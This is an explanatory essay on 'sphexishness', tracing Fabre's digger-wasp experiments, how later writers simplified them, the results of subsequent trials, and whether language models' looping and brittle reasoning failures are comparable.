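# Sphexishness: the digger wasp story, and whether language models show the same brittle competence

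## What is sphexishness, and what does it mean for a competence to have a niche?

Sphexishness is behaviour that looks intelligent until a small interference shows it to be a fixed routine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word from *Sphex*, the Latin name of a genus of digger wasps, after reading how one of them behaves when someone keeps moving her prey. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first reported that behaviour in 1879, and the American engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in 1963. Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column in 1982, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about the wasp over thirty years, mostly when discussing free will. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced these retellings and found that the evidence behind the story was mixed from the start.

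People now also apply the word to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which do difficult work but also fail in ways that look mechanical. Some repeat one sentence until they reach their length limit. Researchers have also reported models that solve a textbook problem but get it wrong when one condition is changed. Whether the comparison with the wasp is sound depends on what the wasp does and on exactly what people claim when they call her sphexish.

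### How a digger wasp stocks her nest

A digger wasp leaves each egg with a store of fresh meat and never sees it hatch. The yellow-winged *Sphex*, which Fabre watched in southern France, first spends a few hours digging a passage two or three inches into sandy ground, with a bend that leads down to an oval cell. Then she catches a cricket, turns it on its back, pins it, and stings it under the neck and at two points further down, close to the nerve centres that drive its legs. The cricket can no longer walk, but it is alive. A dead one would rot within days, long before the larva finished feeding, which takes most of two weeks.

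She carries the cricket home, partly in flight and partly on foot, pulling it along by an antenna. At the entrance she puts it down with its antennae just touching the hole and goes in alone. A few seconds later her head reappears, and she takes hold of the antennae and pulls the cricket down after her. She keeps hunting until the cell is stocked, usually with four crickets, then lays an egg on one of them and seals the cell. A burrow usually has three such cells. When she has filled the last, she sweeps sand back into the passage, wedges it with bits of gravel, and leaves for good. Other digger wasps take grasshoppers or caterpillars, and some follow the steps in a different order, but several also leave the prey outside and go in alone.

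Keijzer calls the experiment on that habit the cricket test. While the wasp is inside, an experimenter moves her prey a few inches from the entrance. After the wasp fetches it back, the experimenter watches whether she pulls it straight in or puts it down and goes in to check again. Fabre did this forty times in a row to one wasp, and she checked every time.

Sphexishness is being stuck in a routine that looks intelligent, without noticing that it no longer serves its purpose. Hofstadter used the term antisphexishness for the opposite, the readiness to notice that one is in a rut and leave it. He joked that the experimenter may have been the one in the rut. He went on to base a view of consciousness on the two concepts.

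### Niche, brittleness, competence and performance

The wasp's routine works well in her ordinary life, where no experimenter interferes. A competence's niche is the range of conditions in which evolution or training formed it and in which it works. For example, a cook who has boiled eggs by the sea for thirty years can rely on a fixed cooking time, but the niche of that rule is low altitude. High in the mountains, water boils at a lower temperature, so the same number of minutes gives a runny egg.

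The idea of a niche becomes circular if a niche is defined as wherever a competence succeeds, because "it fails outside its niche" would then be true of every competence and explain nothing. Evidence can count against the claim only if someone first works out, from the competence's history, where it should stop working. A competence may also extend well past the cases that formed it. For example, a cook who moves to the mountains can probably still sense when a sauce is about to burn.

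Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a small change in conditions. If two common keys on a keyboard are swapped, a fast touch-typist types nonsense, while someone who types with two fingers and looks at the keys hardly slows. Every competence has some niche, but many are not brittle. The egg rule, for example, gradually becomes less accurate at higher altitudes.

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A tired native speaker who garbles a sentence still knows her language's grammar. Performance can also exceed competence, as when a tourist who knows no Hungarian recites one memorised sentence perfectly. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction from cognitive science to machines, whose unhumanlike errors may reflect a deep difference in capacity or something superficial.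 Brittleness is a fact about performance, so inferring a missing competence from it takes a further argument.

### Rigid, blind, or failing

People who call an animal or a program sphexish usually mean that it behaves rigidly, doesn't understand what its behaviour is for, and fails outside its usual conditions. The wasp in the famous story has all three faults, so it is easy to treat them as one.

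Whether behaviour is rigid, whether it is blind, and whether it fails are separate questions. Behaviour is rigid if it stays the same when circumstances change. It is blind if nothing in the system represents what the behaviour is for, so the system cannot stop because the purpose is met, or try something else because the present method cannot meet it. It fails if the results are bad, such as lost eggs or wrong sums.

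Travel offers an example of each fault without the other two:

- A pilot who runs through the same checklist before every flight is rigid. She knows what each item is for, and the list serves her as well at a strange airport as at home.
- A navigation app is blind. It finds a new route when a road closes, and it works in towns its programmers never saw, but nothing in it stands for the driver's reason for going. It will guide her just as well to a wedding that the couple called off last week.
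- A careful driver on ice for the first time fails. She steers, brakes and corrects from one second to the next, and she knows perfectly well that she wants to stay on the road. She slides off it anyway, because every correction she has learned depends on grip.

The cricket test directly measures only rigidity, which an experimenter can gauge by counting the rounds. The counts Keijzer collected from a century of trials vary a good deal, and many wasps pull the prey in after a few rounds. Philosophers, however, have mostly used the wasp as an example of blindness. Keijzer quotes Ruth Millikan, who says the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of her activity well enough to know when she has achieved it. He also quotes Peter Carruthers, who says the wasp appears to have no conception of the goal of the whole sequence.

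Forty identical rounds would fit that reading, but they would also fit a wasp for whom a fresh look at the nest is worth a few seconds each time. Keijzer found that in certain cases there are practical reasons for repeating the visit. If a wasp dragged her cricket in on the fifth round, that would not prove insight either, since a simple reflex that weakens with repetition would produce the same change. To judge whether the repetition is a failure, one would need to know how much time or prey she loses through the extra checks, which a count of rounds doesn't measure.

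### What a language model does

We can ask all of this about a language model too, with the advantage that people built it and can describe how it acquired its abilities. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (or, often, piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It produces essays, proofs and commands to other programs in this way.

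The model learns the probabilities from examples. In pre-training, developers expose it to billions or trillions of pieces of content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. In post-training, developers train it on further examples chosen for a particular use, reward good outputs and penalize bad ones.

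The training distribution is the range of all these examples and how common each kind is. It is the closest thing a model has to the wasp's ancestral way of life, so it is the natural place to look for the model's niche. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged". The leading systems matched or beat experts on many standard examinations but still failed at some basic tasks. They did worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and they struggled with unusual problems. A competence with a niche would produce this pattern. The language evidence is stronger, because anyone can estimate how common a language is before testing the model, whereas it is too easy to call a problem unusual after seeing the model fail.

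Temperature is the setting for how much chance affects the choice of the next word. Suppose a model has reached "the wasp dragged the cricket into her" and gives "burrow" a probability of 0.6, "nest" 0.3 and "hole" 0.1. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so "burrow" becomes more likely. At 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so "nest" and "hole" become more likely. At zero the model always takes the most likely word, so the same text always leads to the same next word. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

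A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred coffee beans. The extra steps can allow a model to discard a bad idea, but they also give it more chances to repeat itself. The report includes repetitive chains of reasoning in its list of failures.

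### The failures that invite the comparison

A model loops when it repeats the same text, step or action without making progress. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same run of thirty words or word-pieces appeared in it at least twenty times. One small model in their study began a contest problem sensibly, then started restating how the problem forms a two-letter word and never recovered.

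Models can also loop in their actions. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reads the results before it acts again. Software can easily catch exact repeats. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) also covers the vaguer case in which an agent's actions differ slightly but go over the same ground "without enough progress". The software then inserts a message suggesting that the agent consider a different next step. This is a sort of antisphexishness from outside, since a separate program detects the repetition.

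The other kind of failure shows up when someone alters a problem. In an old puzzle, a snail in a ten-foot well climbs three feet by day and slips back two by night, so it gets out on the eighth day. A surface change might replace the snail with a beetle in a twelve-foot pipe that climbs four feet and slips back three, which leaves the logic and difficulty the same. A condition change is small but makes the familiar solution wrong. If the snail doesn't slip at night, it gets out on the fourth day, but anyone who applies the usual method will still answer eight.

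Real test sets rarely separate brittleness from difficulty so cleanly. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) is a set of altered mathematics problems in two parts. In the easier part, annotators mostly changed numbers that made no difference to the method. In the harder part, they changed essential conditions, so that a convenient property such as symmetry no longer held, but they also raised the degrees of polynomials and made numbers too large for brute force. Those last two changes make a problem harder for anybody. A model that does badly on the harder part may be using a familiar method that no longer works, or the new problems may be too difficult for it.

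*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a case that resembles the behavior of Fabre's wasp. A small model working as an agent wrote a tool call that failed, then kept repeating it, six times in all. When the software banned exact repeats, the model added extra material to the same call. With an added instruction, it tried four different calls, all of them wrong. The researchers chose this task because it had the most repeats, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is. But the model still failed after the instruction made it try different calls, which suggests that repetition was not the only thing keeping it from a right answer.

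It is also unclear whether this model was outside its niche. Failed commands and error messages are presumably common in the text that models learn from, whereas no naturalist interfered with the wasp's ancestors. Perhaps the model had a real competence that failed when conditions changed slightly, as the wasp's does in the famous story. Or perhaps it could never do the task, and the two cases look alike only because both involve repetition. Do language models fail in the same way as the wasp?

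## What did Fabre see, and how did half of it become a famous story?

Fabre, who invented the cricket test, got different results in different places. He told the whole episode in a few paragraphs at the end of a chapter on the yellow-winged *Sphex* in *The Hunting Wasps* (1916), an English translation whose early chapters first appeared in French in 1879. The famous story comes only from the opening of that account.

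### Three colonies

Fabre was first puzzled by the wasp's visit to her burrow. Most of the hunting wasps he had watched carried their prey straight into the nest, but the cricket-hunter goes in alone first, although her tunnel is wide enough for her to drag the cricket in with her. His best guess was that she was looking for a parasite that had slipped in while she was away. But as far as he knew, the flies that lay their eggs on other insects' provisions never entered the burrows, and a cricket left at the entrance was only easier for them to get at. His only evidence for a parasite was one black wasp of another genus, which he had caught plugging a burrow while a *Sphex*, apparently the owner, made useless dashes at her. He admitted that he had only suspicions and despaired of ever knowing what the visit was for.

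Then Fabre began moving crickets. He stopped after forty rounds with one wasp because he lost patience, so she might have continued. He met the same obstinacy in every other wasp he tried in that colony, but he didn't record how many he tried or how many rounds each one went. He wondered whether the insect obeys a tendency that no circumstances can change, and whether it can learn anything for itself. He wrote that later observations modified "this too absolute view".

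The next year he went back to the same ground, where a new generation was nesting, and got the same result. At another colony some distance away, the wasp changed her behaviour after two or three rounds. She got astride the cricket, took its antennae in her jaws and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. Fabre decided that this time the experimenter was the fool. He had anticipated Hofstadter's joke about who was in the rut, though Hofstadter may never have read the original text. A day later, in a third place, the trick worked every time.

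Fabre attributed the difference to descent. Young wasps nest where their mothers nested, so each colony is something like a family, and he concluded that some families are cleverer than others. He had no way to test this. The colonies might also have differed in their ground or in the wasps' earlier experience of losing prey, and he reported no second visit to either of the later colonies.

### The verdict on instinct

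Six chapters later, in "The Ignorance of Instinct", Fabre described trying the test on the white-edged *Sphex*, which hunts locusts. This wasp went back down alone just as obstinately. He reminded readers of the yellow-winged wasps that had seen through the trick, but called them a minority of "revolutionaries" and the majority "mulish conservatives". Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for thinking the flexible wasps were a minority. They came from one of the three places he had visited, so they were a minority of those he saw, but three places are very little evidence about a whole species.

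The other experiments in that chapter are better evidence for his view than the cricket test. In one, he waited until a Languedocian *Sphex* had laid her egg on her prey and was sealing the burrow for good. He pushed her aside, opened the passage, and took away the prey with the egg on it. She went in, stayed for a few moments, came out, and carefully sealed the empty burrow. Fabre left it alone for nearly a week and found it still sealed and empty, which suggests she hadn't meant to use it again. He got a similar result from a white-edged wasp. After several rounds of the cricket test, he removed her locust altogether. She searched for a long time, went down into the burrow, came up again, and filled in the shaft, although she had never stored anything there.

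The cricket test shows only that the wasp's behavior is rigid, but the sealed burrows come much closer to showing that the wasp is blind to its purpose. It's hard to see what a wasp gains by walling up a nest with no egg in it, especially right after going inside. This evidence is also thin, because Fabre described only one wasp in each case. Still, the sealed burrows would have given philosophers a better example than the famous cricket test of an animal that doesn't grasp the point of what it is doing.

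Another of Fabre's experiments shows a limit to the wasp's competence. The Languedocian *Sphex* drags her prey by its antennae. When Fabre snipped them off, she took hold of the stumps, and when he cut those away too, she gripped one of the feelers beside its mouth. Once he had removed all the feelers, she tried several times to bite the smooth round head, which was far too big for her jaws, and then gave up. She could have dragged the prey by any of its six legs, but she refused one even when he held it under her jaws. When he came back two hours later, she had abandoned both prey and burrow.

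Fabre concluded that instinct knows everything along the paths marked out for it and nothing outside them. This conclusion, which he stated in 1879, is close to the idea of a niche. He therefore expected an insect to succeed under normal conditions and fail under accidental ones. But his own notes make the two hard to separate. He had seen both the yellow-winged and the white-edged wasps lose prey that rolled down sloping ground while they were elsewhere. So prey that moves during the visit is a normal event for at least some of these wasps, and the cricket test is closer to their ordinary life than he supposed.

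He also wrote that experience cannot modify the insect's "blind faculties". That is hard to reconcile with a colony of wasps that changed their method after a few rounds.

Keijzer connects the verdict with Fabre's opposition to evolution. Charles Darwin called him an "inimitable observer", but Fabre believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour. He argued that the instincts of one genus of digger wasps could never have varied appreciably, since any deviation would have meant extinction. The three colonies pose a problem for this position, because if mothers pass on their craft and some lineages have more of it than others, the wasps have the kind of inherited variation that natural selection works on.

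### From one wasp to all wasps

Writers soon began leaving the clever colony out of the story. Keijzer found that the naturalist George Romanes omitted it from a book in 1886, seven years after Fabre published. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham also left it out of their 1898 book, even though they thought Fabre had badly underrated how much wasps vary. They later got a contrary result of their own. But psychologists in the 1920s cited both Fabre and the Peckhams, and treated whether insect behaviour is fixed as an open question.

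The version most people know goes back to *The Science of Life*, a popular work on biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The 1931 edition, which Keijzer quotes, names Fabre, describes the forty rounds, and compares the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each of which starts the next. The same paragraph reports that when the Peckhams repeated the test, their wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. The book leaves out the exceptions that Fabre himself found.

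Dean Wooldridge then retold the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). He had co-founded an aerospace company before he began writing about science, and he had no background in the study of insects. He didn't name his source for the story. Keijzer traced it to *The Science of Life* because that book is among the general references at the end of the chapter. The similar wording makes it almost certain that this was the source, and comparing the two versions shows what Wooldridge changed.

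| | *The Science of Life* (1931) | Wooldridge (1963) |
|---|---|---|
| Why she goes in | "apparently to see that all is well" | "to see that all is well" |
| What she fails to do | she "never thought of pulling the cricket straight in" | she "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in" |
| Who moved the cricket | Fabre | nobody in particular |
| The Peckhams' wasp | dragged the prey in after several rounds | absent |

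The change of tense matters because the first version says what one wasp did while Fabre was moving her cricket, and the second generalizes about the species, or perhaps the whole genus. The loss of "apparently" matters nearly as much. Fabre had only guessed that the wasp was inspecting her burrow, and he despaired of confirming it. Wells and his co-writers kept a trace of his doubt, but Wooldridge stated the purpose as a fact. The story depends on that purpose, because nobody can say the wasp fails to notice that her check is pointless without knowing what the check is for. Wooldridge also got smaller details wrong, giving the wasp one cricket and several eggs, when Fabre's wasp usually put four crickets in a cell with a single egg.

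Keijzer also stresses that the story was hard to trace without Fabre's name, and that few of Wooldridge's readers, who worked in fields such as control theory and what became cognitive science, would have known the literature on wasps or thought to look it up. Wooldridge also gave them a reason to like the story by comparing the wasp's behaviour to subroutines, stored pieces of a computer program that run whenever a certain input triggers them. A wasp that restarts its routine every time the cricket is out of place fits this comparison better than one that drops the routine on the fifth round.

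Dennett first quoted Wooldridge in 1973, in a paper on mechanism and responsibility. The story became a little exaggerated as he kept using it. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), he compared a stupid automaton to the wasp who repeats her burrow-checking routine "till she drops". In Fabre's account, the wasp was still repeating the routine when he gave up. Smith was more careful in *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology*, writing that she goes on endlessly "or at least to the end of an experimenter's patience", which is almost how Fabre had put it.

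### Who named it, and when

Hofstadter took the passage from a later book by Wooldridge, *Mechanical Man* (1968), which repeats it with three small changes. He used the wasp in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), after Dennett had already done so, although Keijzer dates Hofstadter's part in the story from 1982. In the 1979 book, Hofstadter allowed that the wasp's brain might contain rudimentary symbols, but nothing like the human ability to ask what would happen in an imagined situation. In his magazine column of September 1982, he asked whether inspiration can be mechanised.

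Popular accounts disagree about who coined the noun "sphexishness". World Wide Words' *Sphexish* credits Hofstadter with the adjective in 1982 and Dennett with the noun in 1984. Haggard Hawks' *Sphexishness* (2018) credits Hofstadter with the noun, and Hofstadter's essay supports this. After quoting Wooldridge, he wrote "I propose to call the quality here portrayed sphexishness", and named its opposite in the same sentence.

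The 1982 date is slightly uncertain. Hofstadter reprinted his columns as a book in 1985, and the title Haggard Hawks gives for the 1982 essay is very close to the one in the book. If Hofstadter added the sentence for the reprint, Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) had the noun in print first. But according to Keijzer, *Elbow Room* takes the notion of sphexishness from Hofstadter, and Dennett wrote in 2003 that Hofstadter had coined "sphexish". It is therefore very likely that Hofstadter coined both forms in 1982 and that Dennett made them better known.

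### Why people kept telling it

In August 2009 Keijzer searched Google for "Sphex" together with the name of either man and found 967 pages. He also collected statements from books and papers. Kim Sterelny wrote in 1990 that *Sphex* has "a single, invariable behaviour pattern". Achim Stephan wrote in 1999 that the wasps don't remember and that "there is no learning". In 2000 David Fogel compared the routine to a calculator adding ten and ten. In 2003 Matthew Elton wrote that an experimenter can catch out all *Sphex* wasps. These are claims about real insects, and Fabre's second colony refutes Elton's and casts doubt on the rest.

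Some of this was ignorance, because after 1963 nearly everyone in the field relied on one quotation that named no observer. But ignorance can't explain Wooldridge's choice, if his source was the paragraph that reported the Peckhams' result. Nor does it explain why Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp in 2007 to illustrate the difference between cognitive and noncognitive information. They acknowledged in a footnote that a recent book by Keijzer had questioned the example, but replied that the general idea was clear enough anyway. This is a reasonable defence of an illustration, since an invented wasp could illustrate the same distinction, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to show that actual insects fall on one side of it.

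Keijzer offers two explanations for the story's appeal and thinks both may be true. One is that it suits both sides of the argument about mind and matter. A dualist, who holds that the mind is something other than matter, can say that the wasp's cleverness turned out to be mere instinct, so real minds are rare and special. Keijzer puts Fabre in this camp. A materialist such as Wooldridge or Dennett can say that what looked like intelligence turned out to be mechanism, and that human intelligence may turn out the same way. Neither side has much reason to check whether the story is accurate.

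Keijzer shows that people used the story in both directions, and Smith independently found the same pattern in a much older argument. Opponents of materialism used to reason that a material mind would be limited in what it could understand, and that the human mind must be immaterial because it has no such limits. Materialists later kept the first step but concluded that human understanding does have such limits. Smith also reads René Descartes as having claimed, in effect, that animal cunning is sphexish. Descartes had argued that animals which outdo people at one task but show no skill at others must be acting from the arrangement of their organs, without intelligence. The wasp was a vivid new example for an argument that philosophers had known for more than two hundred years.

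Both dualists and materialists could use the story, but that may not be why it survived. Keijzer names only one dualist, Fabre, and the modern retellings he quotes come from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, where the story's usefulness to materialists might have been enough to keep it alive.

His other explanation is psychological. People sort what they see into agents and objects quickly, before any deliberate judgement, and even very simple displays can look alive. Keijzer cites a 2003 study in which Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson found that a display that usually looked alive stopped doing so when viewers could start it at will. He suggests that the cricket test has the same effect on readers. Once the experimenter can make the wasp repeat herself at will, she suddenly seems like a mechanism instead of an agent, and in his view this switch makes the story so striking.

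This is the more interesting idea, but it has less evidence. The experiment used simple displays, and Keijzer cites no test of people reading about the wasp. He calls the two hypotheses "working ideas" and says that someone would still have to show that the analysis is correct.

Fabre's own prose is some evidence against this idea. He had as much control over the first wasp as anyone could want, yet he wrote about her astonishment and disappointment, and conceded that her persistence had beaten his. He clearly still saw her as somebody with a mind. Later writers, who were retelling his trials, added the cog-wheels and subroutines. It would be easy enough to test the idea properly. Some readers would get the forty rounds alone, and others would get the forty rounds followed by the clever colony. Both groups would then be asked whether the wasp seemed to know what she was doing.

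### The correction, and what students read now

Dennett corrected himself in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), forty years after he first quoted Wooldridge. He wrote that the standard account is oversimplified and that the wasp is not quite as stupid as legend has it. Keijzer's paper came out the same year.

The short version is still easy to find. World Wide Words attributes the test to an unnamed "naturalist with a cruel streak" and says the wasp repeated her steps however many times he moved the cricket. Haggard Hawks names Fabre, but replaces the cricket with a caterpillar, sets the scene in his garden, and ends with the wasp checking every time.

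University teaching has changed a little more. NC State University's *Case Study* uses the trial to introduce fixed action patterns, the stereotyped sequences of behavior that a particular stimulus triggers. It quotes Fabre up to the remark about his patience, stopping a few lines before the colony that outwitted him. It also misidentifies the wasp as the Languedocian *Sphex*, whose burrow he robbed, although the quoted passage is about the yellow-winged *Sphex*. But the university does tell students that not every species is so inflexible, and that in a close relative, some wasps behave like Fabre's, some abandon the nest when the prey is moved, and some drag the prey straight into the burrow.

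## Do digger wasps repeat themselves without end, and why do they repeat at all?

None of the later experimenters in Keijzer's survey reported a wasp that repeated her check forty times. Many wasps pulled the prey straight in after a few rounds, some took up to twenty, and some were still checking when the trial ended. Wasps do repeat the check, but the number of repetitions varies by species, by individual, and even from day to day for the same wasp.

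### The later cricket tests

The Peckhams published the first of these tests in 1900. Keijzer found four more sets of trials. Gerard Baerends, a student of the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, ran the test with caterpillars and published the results in 1941. Walter Teschner repeated Baerends's trials and added two more species. W. A. Ribi and L. Ribi tried it on an Australian *Sphex*, and Jane Brockmann tried it on 31 wasps of the species the Peckhams had used.

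| Experimenter | Species | Wasps | Repetitions | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peckhams (1900) | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 1, on three days | 4, then about 4, then 7 | She dragged the prey straight in each day |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | – | up to 20 | The wasps dropped the visit and dragged the prey in |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | – | up to 20 | The wasps broke out |
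| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | – | 3 or 4 at most | The wasps broke out |
| Teschner (1959) | *Podalonia affinis* | 1 | 15 | She grabbed the prey before he could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi (1979) | *Sphex cognatus* | – | "several" | The wasps took the prey straight in |
| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 31 | up to 15 | 12 checked every time, 10 broke out, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish |

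A dash means that Keijzer gives no number of wasps.

The Peckhams' wasp was a great golden digger, which hunts grasshoppers. While she was in her nest, they moved her grasshopper five or six inches. On the first day she went down alone four times, and on the fifth trip she took the grasshopper by the head and backed into the nest with it. The next day she changed her routine after about the same number of trips, but went in head first. On the last day she ran inside seven times before she dragged it in. If she had learned that the grasshopper would be moved, she should have needed fewer trips. Whatever changed in her during a session seems to have worn off before the next one, although one wasp isn't enough to be sure.

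Teschner's *Podalonia* is hard to classify because she might have gone on checking for much longer if the experiment had continued. It ended after fifteen rounds, when she came up so fast that she had hold of her caterpillar before Teschner could reach it.

### Brockmann's 31 wasps

Brockmann's test was part of a five-year study of the great golden digger. She used sixteen places around the nest entrance, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in four directions at right angles. One of these was the spot where the wasp had left the prey. Brockmann moved the prey to the other fifteen in random order, one for each visit, and finally returned it to the wasp's own spot.

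Twelve of the 31 wasps went through the whole procedure and repeated the visit fifteen times. Ten pulled the prey in from one of the other places, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So fewer than two in five behaved as the famous story says every *Sphex* does.

The last step of the procedure serves as a control. When the prey was back on the wasp's own spot, she always drew it in. Fifteen rounds had not left these wasps too tired or confused to complete the routine, so the position of the prey had kept them from completing it.

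Brockmann later retested fourteen wasps. Four stayed in the loop and five broke out. Keijzer does not say what the remaining five did, or whether the four had also been stuck the first time. If the same wasps got stuck both times, some individuals would probably be more rigid than others; otherwise, getting stuck would look more like chance.

A trial that stops after fifteen rounds can't show that a wasp would repeat itself forever. Suppose every wasp had the same 4% chance of pulling the prey straight in on any given round. The chance of fifteen checks in a row would then be $0.96^{15}$, or about 54%. In Brockmann's first test, 12 wasps finished all fifteen rounds and ten broke out, so 55% of these 22 finished. Her totals therefore fit the assumption that every wasp would eventually break out, after 25 rounds on average. They also fit a mixture of wasps that never break out and wasps that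 do so fairly soon. Knowing the round at which each of the ten broke out would help decide between these explanations, because a constant chance would spread the breakouts fairly evenly over the fifteen rounds, while a mixture would put more of them near the start.

Under the same assumption, about one wasp in five would check forty times in a row, so Fabre's record alone can also be explained without an endless loop. He reported that every wasp he tried in that colony was equally stubborn, which is harder to explain this way unless he stopped testing the others much sooner.

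It is also unclear why some wasps broke out of the cycle. A wasp that pulled the prey in from an unusual place may have done so because she had already checked repeatedly, or because the prey was near enough to her usual spot. Brockmann randomised the order of the places, so the two explanations can in principle be separated. Breakouts should cluster at certain places if nearness was the reason, and in later rounds if repetition was.

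### A loop needs only four rules

It takes very little machinery to produce the behaviour in the famous story. Here is a set of rules that would do it:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| She is at the entrance with the prey | Place it there and enter alone |
| She is inside and the nest is clear | Emerge |
| She emerges and the prey is within reach | Pull it in |
| She emerges and the prey is out of reach | Fetch it to the entrance |

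The wasp normally places the prey at the entrance, enters, emerges and pulls it in. In the cricket test, the experimenter moves the prey while she is inside, so she has to fetch it and bring it back to the entrance. Nothing in the rules depends on what happened earlier, so she must then go through the same steps again, and she'll continue for as long as someone keeps moving the prey. The rules contain no instruction to repeat, but they produce a loop when the experimenter keeps returning her to an earlier step.

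For the great golden digger, prey is "within reach" only if it lies within about three centimetres of the entrance, in line with the mound of dug earth, with its head towards the burrow. Moving a cricket "a few inches" easily puts it out of reach.

Adding a counter would reproduce the behavior of the Peckhams' wasp. The counter goes up by one at each visit and returns to zero when the prey is in the nest. Once it reaches some limit, the wasp drags the prey straight in instead of placing it at the entrance. A limit of about four fits her first two days, but the last day needs a limit of seven, so either the limit or the counting has to vary somewhat, even for one wasp. The counter also has to return to zero because she started checking afresh each day.

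This is a tiny addition. The counter stores one number, and it has no information about experimenters or about the purpose of the visit.

A wasp could break out of the loop without any memory. If she had a small, constant chance of skipping the visit each round, she would eventually skip it. Her chance of breaking out would then be the same in the fortieth round as in the first, whereas it would rise over the rounds if she were keeping count.

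### Baerends's ranked states

Baerends explained the loop with a more elaborate theory, in which an insect has a hierarchy of internal states that he called *Stimmungen* (roughly, "moods"). While a state is active, the animal performs only the actions that belong to it. A wasp can adapt by switching to another action within the same state, but drawing in the caterpillar is a low state in the hierarchy with only a few actions, so she has few ways to vary what she does.

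Baerends's own wasps stopped repeating themselves in a way that fits his theory quite well. An *Ammophila adriaansei* normally lays her caterpillar beside the burrow, digs her way in head first, backs out, turns round above the hole and drags the caterpillar in backwards. After the caterpillar had been moved many times, she left out the digging and the visit. She let go of it just long enough to turn round, then seized it again and dragged it in. She had shortened the usual sequence but kept its ending, which is the sort of limited change the theory allows.

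Unlike the four rules, the theory predicts where behaviour will be rigid. The small movements at the bottom of the hierarchy should be hard to change, and larger decisions, such as which nest to supply, should be more flexible. But the theory doesn't explain why *A. adriaansei* can repeat up to twenty times when its relative *A. sabulosa* stops after three or four. Both are drawing in a caterpillar, which presumably has the same rank in both species, so some other difference between them must matter.

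Baerends leaned towards fixity. He warned that much variation in behaviour is only apparent, because the same innate response looks different in different surroundings. Keijzer suspects that Baerends's theory encouraged this emphasis. Teschner used Baerends's methods and also found both fixity and variability, but put more weight on the variability.

### What the visit might be for

Whether the loop is stupid also depends on what the wasp gains from the visit. Researchers have proposed at least three uses for it.

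The simplest explanation is that the wasp needs to turn round. Some of Teschner's *A. sabulosa* went in head first, turned inside the burrow, came out head first, took the prey and backed in with it, so the visit was part of getting into position. To pass the cricket test, such a wasp would have to do something new and turn at the entrance, rather than just skip the visit. Teschner thought the older reports didn't make clear whether Fabre's wasps turned inside, although Fabre's description of the wasp's head reappearing at the entrance suggests that they did.

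Turning round may explain why some species make the visit, but it is a poor guide to how long a wasp will keep repeating it. If it were the whole explanation, the wasps that turn inside should be the most persistent, and Teschner's results don't show that pattern. Other *A. sabulosa* turned above ground and also repeated the visit three or four times. *A. adriaansei* also turns above ground, yet she repeated the visit more than any other wasp in the later tests. The *Podalonia*, which turned inside, repeated it fifteen times.

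Brockmann thought the main danger was jammed prey. The great golden digger's burrow has a shaft with side chambers at right angles to it, and a grasshopper pulled in the wrong way round can easily get stuck. She concluded that the repeated placing and re-entering was "almost certainly an adaptive response" to this problem. This explains the placing best, because a wasp that always starts with the prey's head towards her can always pull it the same way. It is less obvious why she must go inside again, unless the passage may have become blocked in the meantime. That seems possible in loose soil, and Baerends's wasps did some digging on each visit.

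The third proposal, Fabre's own guess, is that the wasp is looking for intruders. The flies he knew of stayed outside, but other parasites go in. *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* (Rosenheim, 2021) describes six summers of observing the digger wasp *Ammophila dysmica* in California's Sierra Nevada. This wasp's worst enemy is a small cuckoo wasp, which finds nests while their owners are digging, remembers where they are, and watches several of them for hours or days. When an owner returns with a caterpillar and opens her nest, the cuckoo wasp tries to slip in and glue its eggs to the caterpillar or the walls. Its larvae eat the caterpillar and nearly always kill the owner's larva. A parasitic fly attacks at the same time, dropping its larvae down the shaft from the rim.

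*A. dysmica* responds to at least some of these attacks. She usually stocks a nest with one or two caterpillars, and Rosenheim found that she was much less likely to bring a second if parasites had got in while she was delivering the first. She apparently detects the cuckoo wasp as it lays and stops stocking a nest that is probably lost. Some intruders are harder to notice. Rosenheim cites an experiment by Jeremy Field and Selina Brace in which wasps of a related species failed to recognise newly dropped fly larvae, but abandoned their nests a day later, when the larvae had had time to kill the egg.

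This gives the wasp a possible reason to look again, because a nest that was clear a minute ago has since stood open while she fetched her prey. But each extra visit also keeps the nest open longer and leaves the prey outside, where a fly can get at it. No one in Keijzer's survey measured whether wasps that check more often lose fewer nests, so intruder detection remains a plausible guess.

### When it pays to check every time

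Brockmann listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up from her burrow. So a wasp in the wild sometimes has to fetch her prey and decide whether to look inside again. A worked example, using only invented numbers, shows when she should.

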